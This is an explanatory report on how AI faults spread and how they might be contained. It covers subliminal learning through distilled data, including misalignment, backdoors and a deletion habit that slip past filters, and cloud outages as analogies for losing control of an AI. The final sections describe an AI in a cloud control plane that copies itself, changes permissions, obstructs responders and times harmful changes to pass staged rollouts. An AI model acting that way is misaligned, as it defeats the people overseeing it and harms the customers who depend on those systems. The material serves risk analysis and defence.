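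Access to the full weights makes it easier to trace which models descend from which. Comparing the distances between models' weights recovered every link in the test trees, but not which model in each link came first. Horwitz and colleagues (2025) developed a way to infer the direction from other properties of the weights. Direction matters because flaws pass only from parent to child. If the fault began in the root model, responders only need to know which models belong to the family. If it began in a later model, they need to know which models descend from that one, and a wrong link can lead them to warn the wrong developers.

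### What a platform can stop

A platform can remove a faulty model from its site, which stops new downloads from that page. Copies that people have already downloaded still work, because a model needs no connection to its developer or the platform to run. Nobody can recall those copies, so they remain in use until each operator replaces them.

Delisting the original also does little about derivatives and repackaged copies, because they have their own pages. The platform can remove the correctly labelled ones along with the original, but it has to find the others first. Removing a whole family would also take down the many derivatives that work well, much as withdrawing a hosted model cuts off customers who have no problem with it. A platform might reasonably put a warning on the derivatives' pages instead and leave the decision to their makers. It should keep a copy of the parent for investigators,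 because Ogawa and colleagues note that one method of detecting planted behaviour in a derivative works less well without the base model's weights.

Delisting a model stops software that downloads it afresh each time it runs. Longpre and colleagues found that much of the traffic for older models comes from outdated programs that load them automatically. Once the model is gone, such a program fails until someone changes it, so delisting may also break a working product without notice.

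Warning users is also difficult, because developers often do not know who has their model. Some require users to share their information before downloading, but Longpre and colleagues found that such models made up only 1.2% of downloads of the most popular models in 2025. Software security teams can look up a faulty component in a public vulnerability database, but Ma and colleagues found no equivalent for models. They had to search user discussions instead, where only 8.9% of the comments that looked relevant described a real problem.

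Even with good warnings, many derivatives would remain unfixed. Ma and colleagues found that 49% of the applications they studied depended on software libraries with known vulnerabilities, although fixed versions were available for about 70% of those applications. Fixing a derivative is harder than updating a library, because publishing a corrected parent does not change existing derivatives. Each maker has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new parent or train the fault out of the existing derivative. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that training the fault out can work even if the maker does not know the cue, but it takes skill and computing power, and some makers will have abandoned their models.

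Some of the remaining copies fall out of use because a better model usually appears within a year and many users switch to it. That is much too slow to stop an agent that is already causing harm, so responders would have to cut off its credentials or network access at each organization that runs it. Retiring the weights also does not remove the disposition from other models that developers have trained on their output.

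## Training on another model's output

A model's behaviour can pass to another model without anyone sharing its weights. In distillation, someone trains a second model, called the student, on the answers of the first, called the teacher. The two models can belong to companies whose only contact is a customer account.

The cases in this section are only analogies for a teacher that starts to act outside its authorization while others are still training on its answers, because none of them involved an AI doing so. In the experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher an unwanted trait. In the copying campaigns that Anthropic has reported, people at rival firms decided to copy its model.

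### How distillation works

Suppose a firm wants a cheap model for its help desk. It sends 50,000 customer questions to a large model, the teacher, and stores the answers. Automatic checks remove answers with banned words or wrong results, and another AI model may read the rest for anything unsafe. The firm then fine-tunes a small model, the student, on the questions and the remaining answers. Training lowers the same loss as any fine-tuning, but the answers come from the teacher, so the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. In soft-label distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher gave to words it did not choose. These carry more information per answer, but the developer needs closer access to the teacher to get them.

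Distillation is one use of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated. Developers also have models write practice tasks and grade other models' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

A student model imitates whatever the teacher model's answers contain. If those answers show an agent working around a blocked permission, the student will tend to learn to do the same, so developers rely on a filter to remove such examples. The filter checks each answer's content, but some traits can pass to the student through content that looks harmless.

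### Traits that the data does not mention

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. The sequences did not mention the animal, but a student model trained only on them sometimes named the cat as its favourite or answered with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a Qwen model. Liu, Dong and colleagues report in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) that the same procedure can also transfer misalignment.

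*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has since demonstrated the finding on seven more tasks. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that learned capabilities can also pass this way, as can backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a cue triggers. It does not explain why the transfer is strong in some settings and weak in others.

Liu and colleagues propose that the student drifts towards the trait in many tiny steps. Suppose a teacher that has been told to love owls continues a sequence with 482 in 3.0% of cases, while the same model without that instruction does so in 2.9%. For a prompt *p* and a response *r*, the preference gap is

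*G* = log *P*(*r* | owl instruction, *p*) − log *P*(*r* | neutral instruction, *p*),

where the second term is an average over several neutral instructions. The gap for 482 is only 0.034, and other responses have negative gaps. Averaged over the teacher's own output, though, the gap cannot be negative, because the teacher chooses more often the responses that its instruction makes more likely.

A student with the same starting weights links the same numbers to owls, so training on them moves it slightly in the direction the owl instruction would have moved it. After *T* steps its drift in that direction is *S_T* + *N_T*, where *S_T* is the accumulated push from the gaps and *N_T* is everything else, including noise. The drift must be positive once *S_T* exceeds the size of *N_T*. In the experiments, an example's gap barely predicted the effect of a single step, with correlations of 0.05 to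 0.27. Over 200 steps, training on groups of examples with larger gaps produced more drift, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. This would explain why an inspector who reads the examples one by one finds nothing wrong.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related account based on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activations to bring out a trait. Traits that a steering vector could not bring out, such as a liking for raccoons or frogs, did not pass to student models either.

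Researchers still dispute how large the effect is outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Liu's team used LoRA, as did the two teams whose experiments on agents and maths training are described below, so their results may not apply to a developer who retrains all of a model's weights.

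### Does it cross between model families?

If the mechanism depends on shared associations, transfer should be weaker between models that started from different weights, and it mostly is. Liu and colleagues trained students on number sequences from a malicious teacher. When the teacher and student were the same Qwen model, the student gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time. In all six pairings of different models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the rate was below 1%, even though the researchers had picked the quarter of the sequences expected to influence each student most. Llama students of a Llama teacher also stayed below 1%, so shared weights did not guarantee transfer.

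This limit protects less than it might seem to, because firms that have never dealt with one another often build on the same open-weight model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) gives an example in which a trait also passed between models that shared only an earlier version. The experiment used Llama models that other researchers had given a secret quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and then trained to deny it. When asked directly, these teacher models admitted the quirk in 22% of answers on average. Students with the same starting model as their teacher admitted it in up to 65% of answers, and students that shared only the earlier pretrained version did so in up to 63%. Students based on a smaller Llama model with different weights reached only 18%.

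An investigator who suspects a model of hiding a disposition could use this result by distilling the model into its own earlier version and questioning the student, which might be less practised at hiding it. For some quirks, students confessed more and then less as training went on, perhaps because they also learned to conceal the quirks.

Simple traits seem to pass between model families more easily than complex ones. Prasanna and colleagues found that a liking for an animal passed from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student, though they caution that the student may only have picked up the animal's name as a prominent word. They also cite work by Draganov and colleagues, who found that even backdoors could pass between families and survive filtering and paraphrasing. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer of preferences about animals,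 trees and colours between small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, though the effect could still be small. On current evidence, a complex disposition is much less likely to pass unnoticed between unrelated models than within a family, but using models from different families does not guarantee protection.

### An agent that inherits a habit of deleting

The experiment closest to loss of control involves agents that act on files and accounts. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer, until it deleted readily. They then had it write plans for safe tasks, such as recording the results of a test, and collected 400 of these plans. They threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including the words "delete",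 "remove" and "wipe". They trained a student model with the same starting weights on the remaining plans.

The student then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or choose a reversible action such as archiving. In a second test, the agent had up to eight turns to use tools on a simulated system and could inspect the system before acting.

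| Model tested | Destructive action first, one-step plan | Destructive action first, working tools | Runs that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

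The controls in the second and third rows show that part of the one-step result is unrelated to the teacher's tendency to delete. Distillation taught all the students to commit immediately to a single action, which was sometimes destructive. When the students could investigate first, those with harmless teachers chose almost the same first actions as the untrained model, but those with the deletion-prone teacher did not.

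Results varied widely between training runs, with three runs of the one-step test giving 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. Larger models also inherited the habit. The rate was 33.1% for a model with 14 billion parameters, against a baseline of 3.8%, and 22.8% for one with 32 billion, against 6.6%. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5%, against a baseline of 16.2%, but one of its three runs fell below the baseline. In a more realistic benchmark of shell commands, which tested a different unsafe habit, the effect was two cases in 26, and Dang and colleagues do not base their claim on that result.

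Two findings suggest the danger is limited. When students were explicitly told not to destroy anything, they obeyed in at least 97% of trials in nearly every test. And when the researchers trained a teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase, its students inherited none of that behaviour, although the teacher itself had learned it only weakly.

A stricter filter did not help. An AI auditor told to flag any hint of disposal removed one of the 1,200 surviving records, and the students' average rate was 41.8% afterwards. Dang and colleagues raise the possibility that the earlier filter created the signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's records but almost none of the controls', so the selection of surviving tasks could carry information that no single record contains. Runs in which the filter removed more records tended to produce worse students, though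 this could be chance. If the explanation is right, a dataset could pass on the habit even if an inspector correctly approved every record in it.

### How much data it takes

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) studied how much training data it takes for a student model to pick up a trait from its teacher, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A teacher that agreed with users' false statements more than 90% of the time wrote sequences of random numbers. They then trained copies of a well-behaved student on between 100 and 8,000 of these sequences. At about 250 sequences, the share of sycophantic answers jumped by more than 50 percentage points to about 94%, and more data changed it little. The students also scored worse on truthfulness, helpfulness and other qualities unrelated to the sequences.

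With a threshold of this kind, the effect of a partial cut depends on whether it keeps the number of contaminated examples below the threshold. If a student would otherwise receive 8,000 contaminated examples and 250 are enough to cause the problem, a cut with 10% leakage lets through 800 and has almost no effect, while a cut with 3% leakage lets through 240 and may prevent the problem.

The 250 figure is unlikely to hold elsewhere. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the scoring relied on a simple program that measures how similar two sentences are. The students also trained only on the teacher's sequences, so the experiment does not show what happens when the same 250 are mixed into millions of ordinary examples.

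### What weakens the transfer, and what it costs

Prasanna and colleagues tried to pass on a teacher model's abilities without its unwanted trait. They instructed the teacher, a Qwen model, to love owls, wolves or elephants, as a stand-in for misalignment. It answered 16,000 chat questions and maths problems, and the researchers removed every answer that mentioned the animal or anything related to it. A Llama student trained on the remaining answers still named the animal as its favourite 34% of the time.

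| Change to the training | Student names the animal | Accuracy on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, each repeated 16 times | 2% | About the same |
| Questions reworded | 22% | 78% |
| Answers reworded in pieces | 11% | 73% |
| Whole answers reworded | 5% | 53% |

Training the student repeatedly on the same examples gave the best trade-off between reducing the trait and keeping the teacher's reasoning. Prasanna and colleagues do not know why this works, but they suspect that the student memorizes the wording of the repeated examples and picks up less of the faint pattern behind them. Vir and Bhatnagar's student models acquired a trait from far fewer examples, so a small dataset is not a safeguard by itself. Rewording the answers removed the trait, but it also removed much of the reasoning that made the teacher worth copying.

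Another method, inoculation prompting, tells the student during training that it has the unwanted trait and drops that instruction afterwards, so that the student links the trait to the instruction. It did not reduce maths ability, but it worked well only when the instruction named the exact animal. Liu and colleagues tested a defence that penalizes the student for drifting along a known trait direction. It cut malicious answers in a Qwen student from 29.5% to 6.4% without reducing accuracy on the training task. Both methods require the developer to know which trait to look for, and a developer who distils from a model with an undiscovered fault does not know this.

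### Copying from Claude

If Anthropic is right, distillation between companies already happens on a large scale. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, which agents depend on.

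Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the laboratories that copied it went through resellers that operate networks of accounts under false pretences. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. In September, after several US agencies warned about Chinese distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation.

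Much of the reaction in the West was also unsympathetic. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Elon Musk called the company "guilty", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude*. These replies question Anthropic's right to complain but don't dispute its factual claims.

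Anthropic identified the laboratories from its own records of internet addresses, payments and request data, with some confirmation from unnamed partners, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The number of exchanges also does not show how much a student model learned from them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that this is hard to measure from outside. It also reports that OpenAI and Google described similar attempts on their models. Large-scale copying therefore seems likely, but its effect on the Chinese models remains uncertain.

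Anthropic's accusations have grown since. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had written to US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), names at least seven laboratories. It attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of almost three million a day. It also attributes 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, about 80 times the figure Anthropic had given for DeepSeek's whole earlier campaign. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the bans in February did not end the copying.

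Anthropic's account also shows how this channel could feed the previous one. Infobae reports that Alibaba turned records of Claude's reasoning into training data for three generations of Qwen models. Claude and Qwen are separate model families, so a hidden trait would probably pass weakly, if at all. But a habit visible in the records would pass by imitation, and if Alibaba published the weights, every model derived from them would start with that habit.

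### What closing the accounts leaves behind

A provider can close an account immediately, but Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Detecting a campaign takes longer than closing an account. According to Lawfare, the Alibaba campaign described in Anthropic's letter ran from 22 April to 5 June, which is 45 days at an average of 640,000 exchanges a day.

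Suppose a faulty update gives a hosted model a tendency to work around blocked permissions, and the provider restores the old version after five days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This fixes the problem for the provider's own customers. But in those five days, a laboratory copying the model's answers at Alibaba's reported rate would have collected 3.2 million of them. It may train a student model on those answers weeks later and release it after that, so the tendency could reappear in another company's product months after the provider restored the old version.

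| What to cut | Who can cut it | Time to cut | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the teacher | The provider | Immediate for a known account | Accounts it has not found, and replacements |
| Collected answers | Whoever holds them | As soon as the holder decides to delete them | Copies passed to others |
| Students already trained | The student's developer | As long as a new training run takes | Released weights, and other models trained on the student |

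The second and third steps depend on people the provider may be unable to reach. The provider could announce the faulty model's version and dates, and honest customers who keep records could discard the affected answers. Covert copiers are less likely to come forward, and some developers may not know which model produced the answers they have. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Anyone who distilled from those services may have trained on Claude's answers without knowing it.

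A student model can later become a teacher, and Vir and Bhatnagar warn that it may then be impossible to trace a failure to a single model. Dang and colleagues recommend that developers record which models a student learned from and test both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks, since the training data may show no sign of a problem. A developer can test the student without help from the teacher's provider, even if the teacher is no longer available.

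### Model output on the public web

People also post AI-generated text, code and conversations on public websites, where developers collect them as training data. A model's output can reach other companies this way without a deliberate campaign, and closing accounts would not stop it. How much contamination this causes is unknown.

One uncertainty is how dilution affects subliminal learning. In the experiments, most or all of a student's training data came from one teacher, whereas web text mixes human writing with the output of many models, often after editing. When Prasanna and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the teacher's data with answers from an unbiased model, the trait weakened, which suggests that heavy dilution would weaken it much further. The concentration at which it would disappear is unknown.

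A model trained from scratch does not share starting weights with the models whose output it is trained on, so most hidden traits should not transfer. This protection is weaker when a developer continues training an existing model on web text that contains that model's earlier output.

Visible behaviour is the more plausible risk. Tice and colleagues found that changing about 1% of a model's pretraining text, using documents that openly described AI behaviour, shifted how often the model chose misaligned actions. Published logs of agents breaking rules could work in the same way, even when people post them as warnings. Developers can filter out such text if they recognize it. They can also train on a copy of the web from before the faulty model's release, but the new model would not know about later events.

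## Cloud providers as a shared point of failure

Two firms that share no AI model, training data or software supplier may still rent their servers from the same company. A cloud provider runs data centres and rents out computing power, storage and networks, so a fault at the provider can stop thousands of customers at once. An AI system that got out of control inside a provider could reach the same customers.

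The three outages in this section are analogies for an AI loss of control. Software defects caused two of them and a power failure caused the third. They are useful because the providers have published detailed accounts of how each fault spread from one service to another and how long the repairs took.

### Who rents from the largest providers

Three American companies received most of the $167.7 billion that customers spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS) took 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) also lists Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX (including its AI business xAI) at 3%, and Anthropic and the AI cloud company CoreWeave at 2% each.

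AI laboratories are among the cloud providers' biggest customers. OpenAI, a longtime Microsoft customer, agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS, and Anthropic uses Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Some laboratories now sell cloud services too. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. An AI developer's experiments, a bank's payments and a hospital's records may therefore all run on one provider's infrastructure.

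Market shares understate the dependence, because firms also rely on whichever clouds their suppliers use. Suppose a company has ten suppliers, and each chose its main cloud independently, with probabilities equal to these shares. The chance that at least one runs on AWS is 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or 95%. Many firms would not know which suppliers do. In ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, Scott Dawson of the payments company DECTA asks how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

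### Regions, zones and the control plane

A provider divides its cloud into regions, such as London or Northern Virginia. Most regions contain several availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and networks, so that one zone can fail without the others failing.

The control plane is the part of a cloud service that starts, configures and routes resources, as distinct from the part that does customers' work. If it fails, a website on a server that is already running may keep working, but its owner cannot start a second server or redirect visitors. Parts of the control plane also depend on one another. For example, the system that starts servers may keep its records in the provider's own database service, and so stop working when the database does.

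### AWS in October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS's customers use and many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program called the Planner regularly lists the machines that should receive traffic, and another called the Enactor updates the DNS addresses to match. AWS runs three copies of the Enactor so that updates continue if one fails.

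On the night of 19 October, one Enactor fell behind. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia, another Enactor had installed a much newer list. The slow Enactor overwrote this with its old one, which the faster Enactor then deleted in its usual clean-up of outdated lists. This left the address record empty, and no Enactor could repair it because the deletion had also put the system into an inconsistent state.

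| What failed in Northern Virginia | How the fault reached it | Duration (Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Programs could not find its address | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am |
| Starting new servers | The launch system depends on DynamoDB | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm |
| Load balancers, which spread traffic across servers | New servers started before their network settings arrived, so health checks failed | 5:30 am to 2:09 pm |

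Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored the address record by 2:25 am. The disruption lasted until 2:20 pm, so more than 80% of it came after they fixed the original fault.

The launch system holds a lease on every physical server and uses the DynamoDB database to check each one every few minutes. During the database outage, the leases expired. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am engineers began to limit incoming requests and restart the launch system machine by machine, and it had its leases back by 5:28 am. It then passed a backlog of network settings to the next system, which also slowed down. The load balancers' health checks wrongly took healthy machines out of service until engineers switched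 off that automatic response at 9:36 am.

Servers that were already running kept working throughout, but some effects spread to other regions. Some customers elsewhere in the world could not sign in to AWS's management console. For about an hour and a half, customers of the data-analysis service Redshift in every region could not run queries with their AWS user credentials, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as designed, but it locked out legitimate customers because a subsystem that held account data returned invalid data instead of no response.

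The fault spread inside AWS by contagion, along dependencies that engineers could trace afterwards. AWS customers experienced it as a common-mode failure and could do nothing about the cause.

### Microsoft 365 in November 2026

Requests to Microsoft 365, which includes email, meetings and file storage, pass through gateway servers that direct each one to the right service. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a defective fix on these servers. Under certain heavy loads, tasks queued for the same resource until the server stopped responding. According to Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the fix went out in stages over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines, while the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores.

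At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, traffic for the meetings service Teams switched to a backup route through the gateway that also carries the email service Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of this gateway's capacity was out of service. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas the day before, Lamanna had attributed it to an unrelated issue. According to both accounts, the servers would have coped without the defect.

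The outage began at 16:20 UTC, during peak traffic in North America. As servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management moved their users to other servers, which then failed too. In less than two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, although El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies that figure to North America only. Isolation between the gateway's thousands of capacity units should have contained the failure, but iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that "a separate issue", which Lamanna did not explain, prevented this.

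Both kinds of spread contributed. Every server had the same defect, as in a common-mode failure, but the servers failed one after another because each failure sent more traffic to the remaining servers. Removing either the defect or the redirection of traffic would have prevented the cascade.

*Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) counts more than 7.7 million user reports on the outage-tracking site Downdetector in 60 hours, with at least 1,000 from each of more than 90 countries and territories. Reports about Google's Gmail rose more than 40-fold, probably because Gmail users blamed Gmail when their emails to Outlook users bounced. British hospitals cancelled some operations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* notes that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic also lost service, as their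 connections to Microsoft 365 returned errors.

### When the remaining servers overload

Suppose a group of identical servers shares its work evenly and each runs at utilization *u*, the fraction of its capacity in use. If a share *f* of them fails and the total work stays the same, the load on each remaining server is multiplied by

1/(1 − *f*).

When 14% of servers are offline, the load on each remaining server is multiplied by 1/0.86, an increase of about 16%. If *u* is the servers' utilization before the outage and *f* is the fraction offline, the remaining servers overload when *u*/(1 − *f*) exceeds 1, which happens once *f* exceeds 1 − *u*.

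| Utilization before the failure | Utilization with 14% offline | Share that can fail before the rest overload |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 50% |
| 70% | 81% | 30% |
| 80% | 93% | 20% |
| 90% | 105% | 10% |

Past that point the process speeds up, because each failure adds to the load on those still running. When 80% have failed, each of the rest carries five times its normal load.

A defect like Microsoft's lowers the load at which a server stops responding. If servers fail at a fraction *c* of their proper capacity, a cascade starts once the fraction offline, *f*, exceeds 1 − *u*/*c*, where *u* is utilization before the failure. In a hypothetical system, the defect makes servers fail at 68% of capacity, and they normally run at 50%. Up to 26% of them can go offline without starting a cascade, so losing 14% does no harm. If traffic from another service raises utilization to 60%, the limit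 falls to 12%, and losing 14% is enough to start a cascade. Without the defect, the limit at 60% utilization would be 40%. A fault can therefore stay hidden for three months and then bring down most of a system in two hours.

The same arithmetic explains the slow recovery. Suppose a group of 100 servers has enough work for 60, but only 20 are running. If engineers restart ten more, those 30 servers face the work of 60 and fail again. To prevent this, engineers must either bring at least 60 into service at once or turn some of the work away. AWS limited requests, while Microsoft repaired its servers in large blocks, in some cases more than half a region at a time.

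Partitions contain a cascade by preventing servers in one group from taking on another group's work. But they also prevent a group in trouble from using another group's spare capacity. Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and to partition the gateway's capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). That should make global outages rarer, but small ones may become more common.

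### One zone in London

A cloud outage can cross borders even when no software defect caused it. On the morning of 20 October 2026, one of Google Cloud's three London zones lost power. Google found that a faulty controller had kept the emergency generators from taking over when the batteries ran down, according to Financial Express (2026). Customers of several British banks had trouble reaching their accounts, and remote court hearings in England and Wales lost their video system. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the financial app Revolut had problems with card payments and transfers across Europe, so the power fault affected people in countries where Google's own data centres were working normally. IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) describes how some services in London's other two zones also had errors, and customers had difficulty creating new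 workloads.

### If the cause were an AI with control-plane access

AI agents already work on cloud infrastructure, as the Amazon outage of December 2025 showed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into clusters that belonged to Hugging Face, not to the underlying cloud provider. No AI is publicly known to have taken over a cloud provider's own control plane.

An AI with that access could start servers to run copies of itself, change who can access which accounts and reroute traffic. It could also interfere with the people trying to stop it, because they work through some of the same systems. During the 2025 outage, AWS's engineers had to repair key internal tools before they could make much progress on the recovery. When Microsoft 365 went down in January 2026, Microsoft's status page also seemed to fail, and The Stack (2026) suggests that the page may have been running on the affected infrastructure.

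Providers separate regions and release changes in stages so that a bad change shows up on a few machines first. These safeguards should make such a takeover hard to extend, but a staged release catches only changes that do harm right away. Microsoft's July fix passed every stage because nothing triggered its defect until November. An AI could get a harmful change through the same way by making it wait for a particular date or signal.

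An AI in the control plane could also be harder to notice than an outage, because it need not break anything. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, warns that AI systems can degrade silently, giving wrong answers on time and in the expected format while every monitor shows a healthy service. AWS's support centre had a small version of this problem because it was built to handle a subsystem that stopped responding, but not one that gave wrong responses.

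Once the provider knows, it can choose among cuts of very different cost.

| Cut | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the AI's known credentials | Access through those credentials | Accounts and servers that the AI has set up for itself |
| Freeze all control-plane changes | New servers, new permissions and rerouting | Existing servers, including any that the AI uses |
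| Shut down a region or the whole cloud | Everything there | Copies of the AI elsewhere |

Providers have already used partial freezes against ordinary faults. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide after the 2025 outage. During an Azure outage of more than eight hours that same month (CRN, *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*), Microsoft blocked further configuration changes to the affected service and restored the last working version.

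A full freeze would gain time with only moderate disruption, because most customers could keep working on the servers they already had. But it could not last long, because cloud software constantly replaces machines and renews credentials. In the AWS outage, some Redshift clusters went out of service because their credentials expired and no replacement machines could start. AWS finished repairing them only on the morning of 21 October, 28 hours after the fault began. Services that need extra servers at busy times would also fail.

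If the AI was already running on customers' servers and the provider could not tell which, its remaining option would be to suspend every customer. Anthropic faced the same problem on a far smaller scale when it suspended Fable 5 for all customers. The Microsoft outage gives an idea of the cost. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes an Anderson Economic Group estimate that losing one company's office services for a single day caused about $7 billion in losses. That is five times the $1.4 billion above which Stix and colleagues treat a loss of control as more than a Deviation. If a provider thought there was a 10% chance of a serious loss of control, a shutdown that caused $7 billion in losses would be worthwhile only if the provider expected the loss of control to cause more than $70 billion of harm.

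The $7 billion figure is rough. Financial Express cites an estimate of $300 million to $500 million for insured losses, which are only part of the total.

### What backups achieved

Customers cannot repair a provider's control plane, so their way to contain a failure is to stop relying on it. How well this worked in the three outages depended mostly on what customers had set up beforehand.

| Outage | Original fault repaired after | Most service back after | What helped |
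|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 14.5 hours | Copies of data in other regions |
| Google London, October 2026 | Just under 6 hours | 6 to 8 hours | Capacity already running elsewhere |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | 15 hours, on part of the capacity | Almost 24 hours | Failover, for Teams and file storage but not email |

AWS customers who had kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use them throughout the outage, although new data was slow to replicate to and from Northern Virginia. The copies had fully caught up seven minutes after AWS restored the address record. A second region is therefore a good defence against a regional fault, as long as access to it does not depend on the first, as console sign-in did for some customers.

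Plans to start replacement servers after a failure are much weaker than backups that are already running. Customers could not start new servers in Northern Virginia for hours, and in London they had trouble creating workloads when they needed them. Customers therefore need to keep backups running, and pay for them, all year.

Moving customers to backup systems can overload those systems. If a provider has three equally busy regions and all the customers of one move to the other two, each of those gets 50% more work and becomes overloaded if it was more than two-thirds full. The Teams failover that helped set off Microsoft's outage was a routine resilience measure. But Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered sooner than Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, because they could move off the faulty gateway and it could not.

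Some losses from cloud outages are permanent. Financial Express reports that damage attributed to drone strikes in March 2026 disabled AWS's regions in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, that both were still listed as open incidents on 10 November, and that some data held only there could not be restored.

A second region with the same provider may offer no protection against an AI in the control plane, because the provider manages both regions. A second provider would help, unless the AI had found credentials for it in the first provider's systems. None of the three outages tested this, because each stayed within one provider.

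### How long it takes to leave a provider

A customer without a working backup would have to move to another provider, which takes far longer than any of the outages lasted. Copying one petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about nine days at full speed. The customer must then rebuild any systems that relied on the old provider's own products, such as DynamoDB, and test them before using them for payments or patient records.

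The EU's Data Act lets customers leave a cloud provider with at most two months' notice, after which the provider must normally complete the switch within 30 days. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider may take up to seven months. The US Defense Department's six-month allowance for replacing Claude is similar, although the department was replacing a model and not a whole cloud. Because leaving can take months, customers can use it to reduce their exposure before or after a loss of control, but during one they can cut ties only as quickly as they can switch to an alternative that already exists.

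### What regulators require

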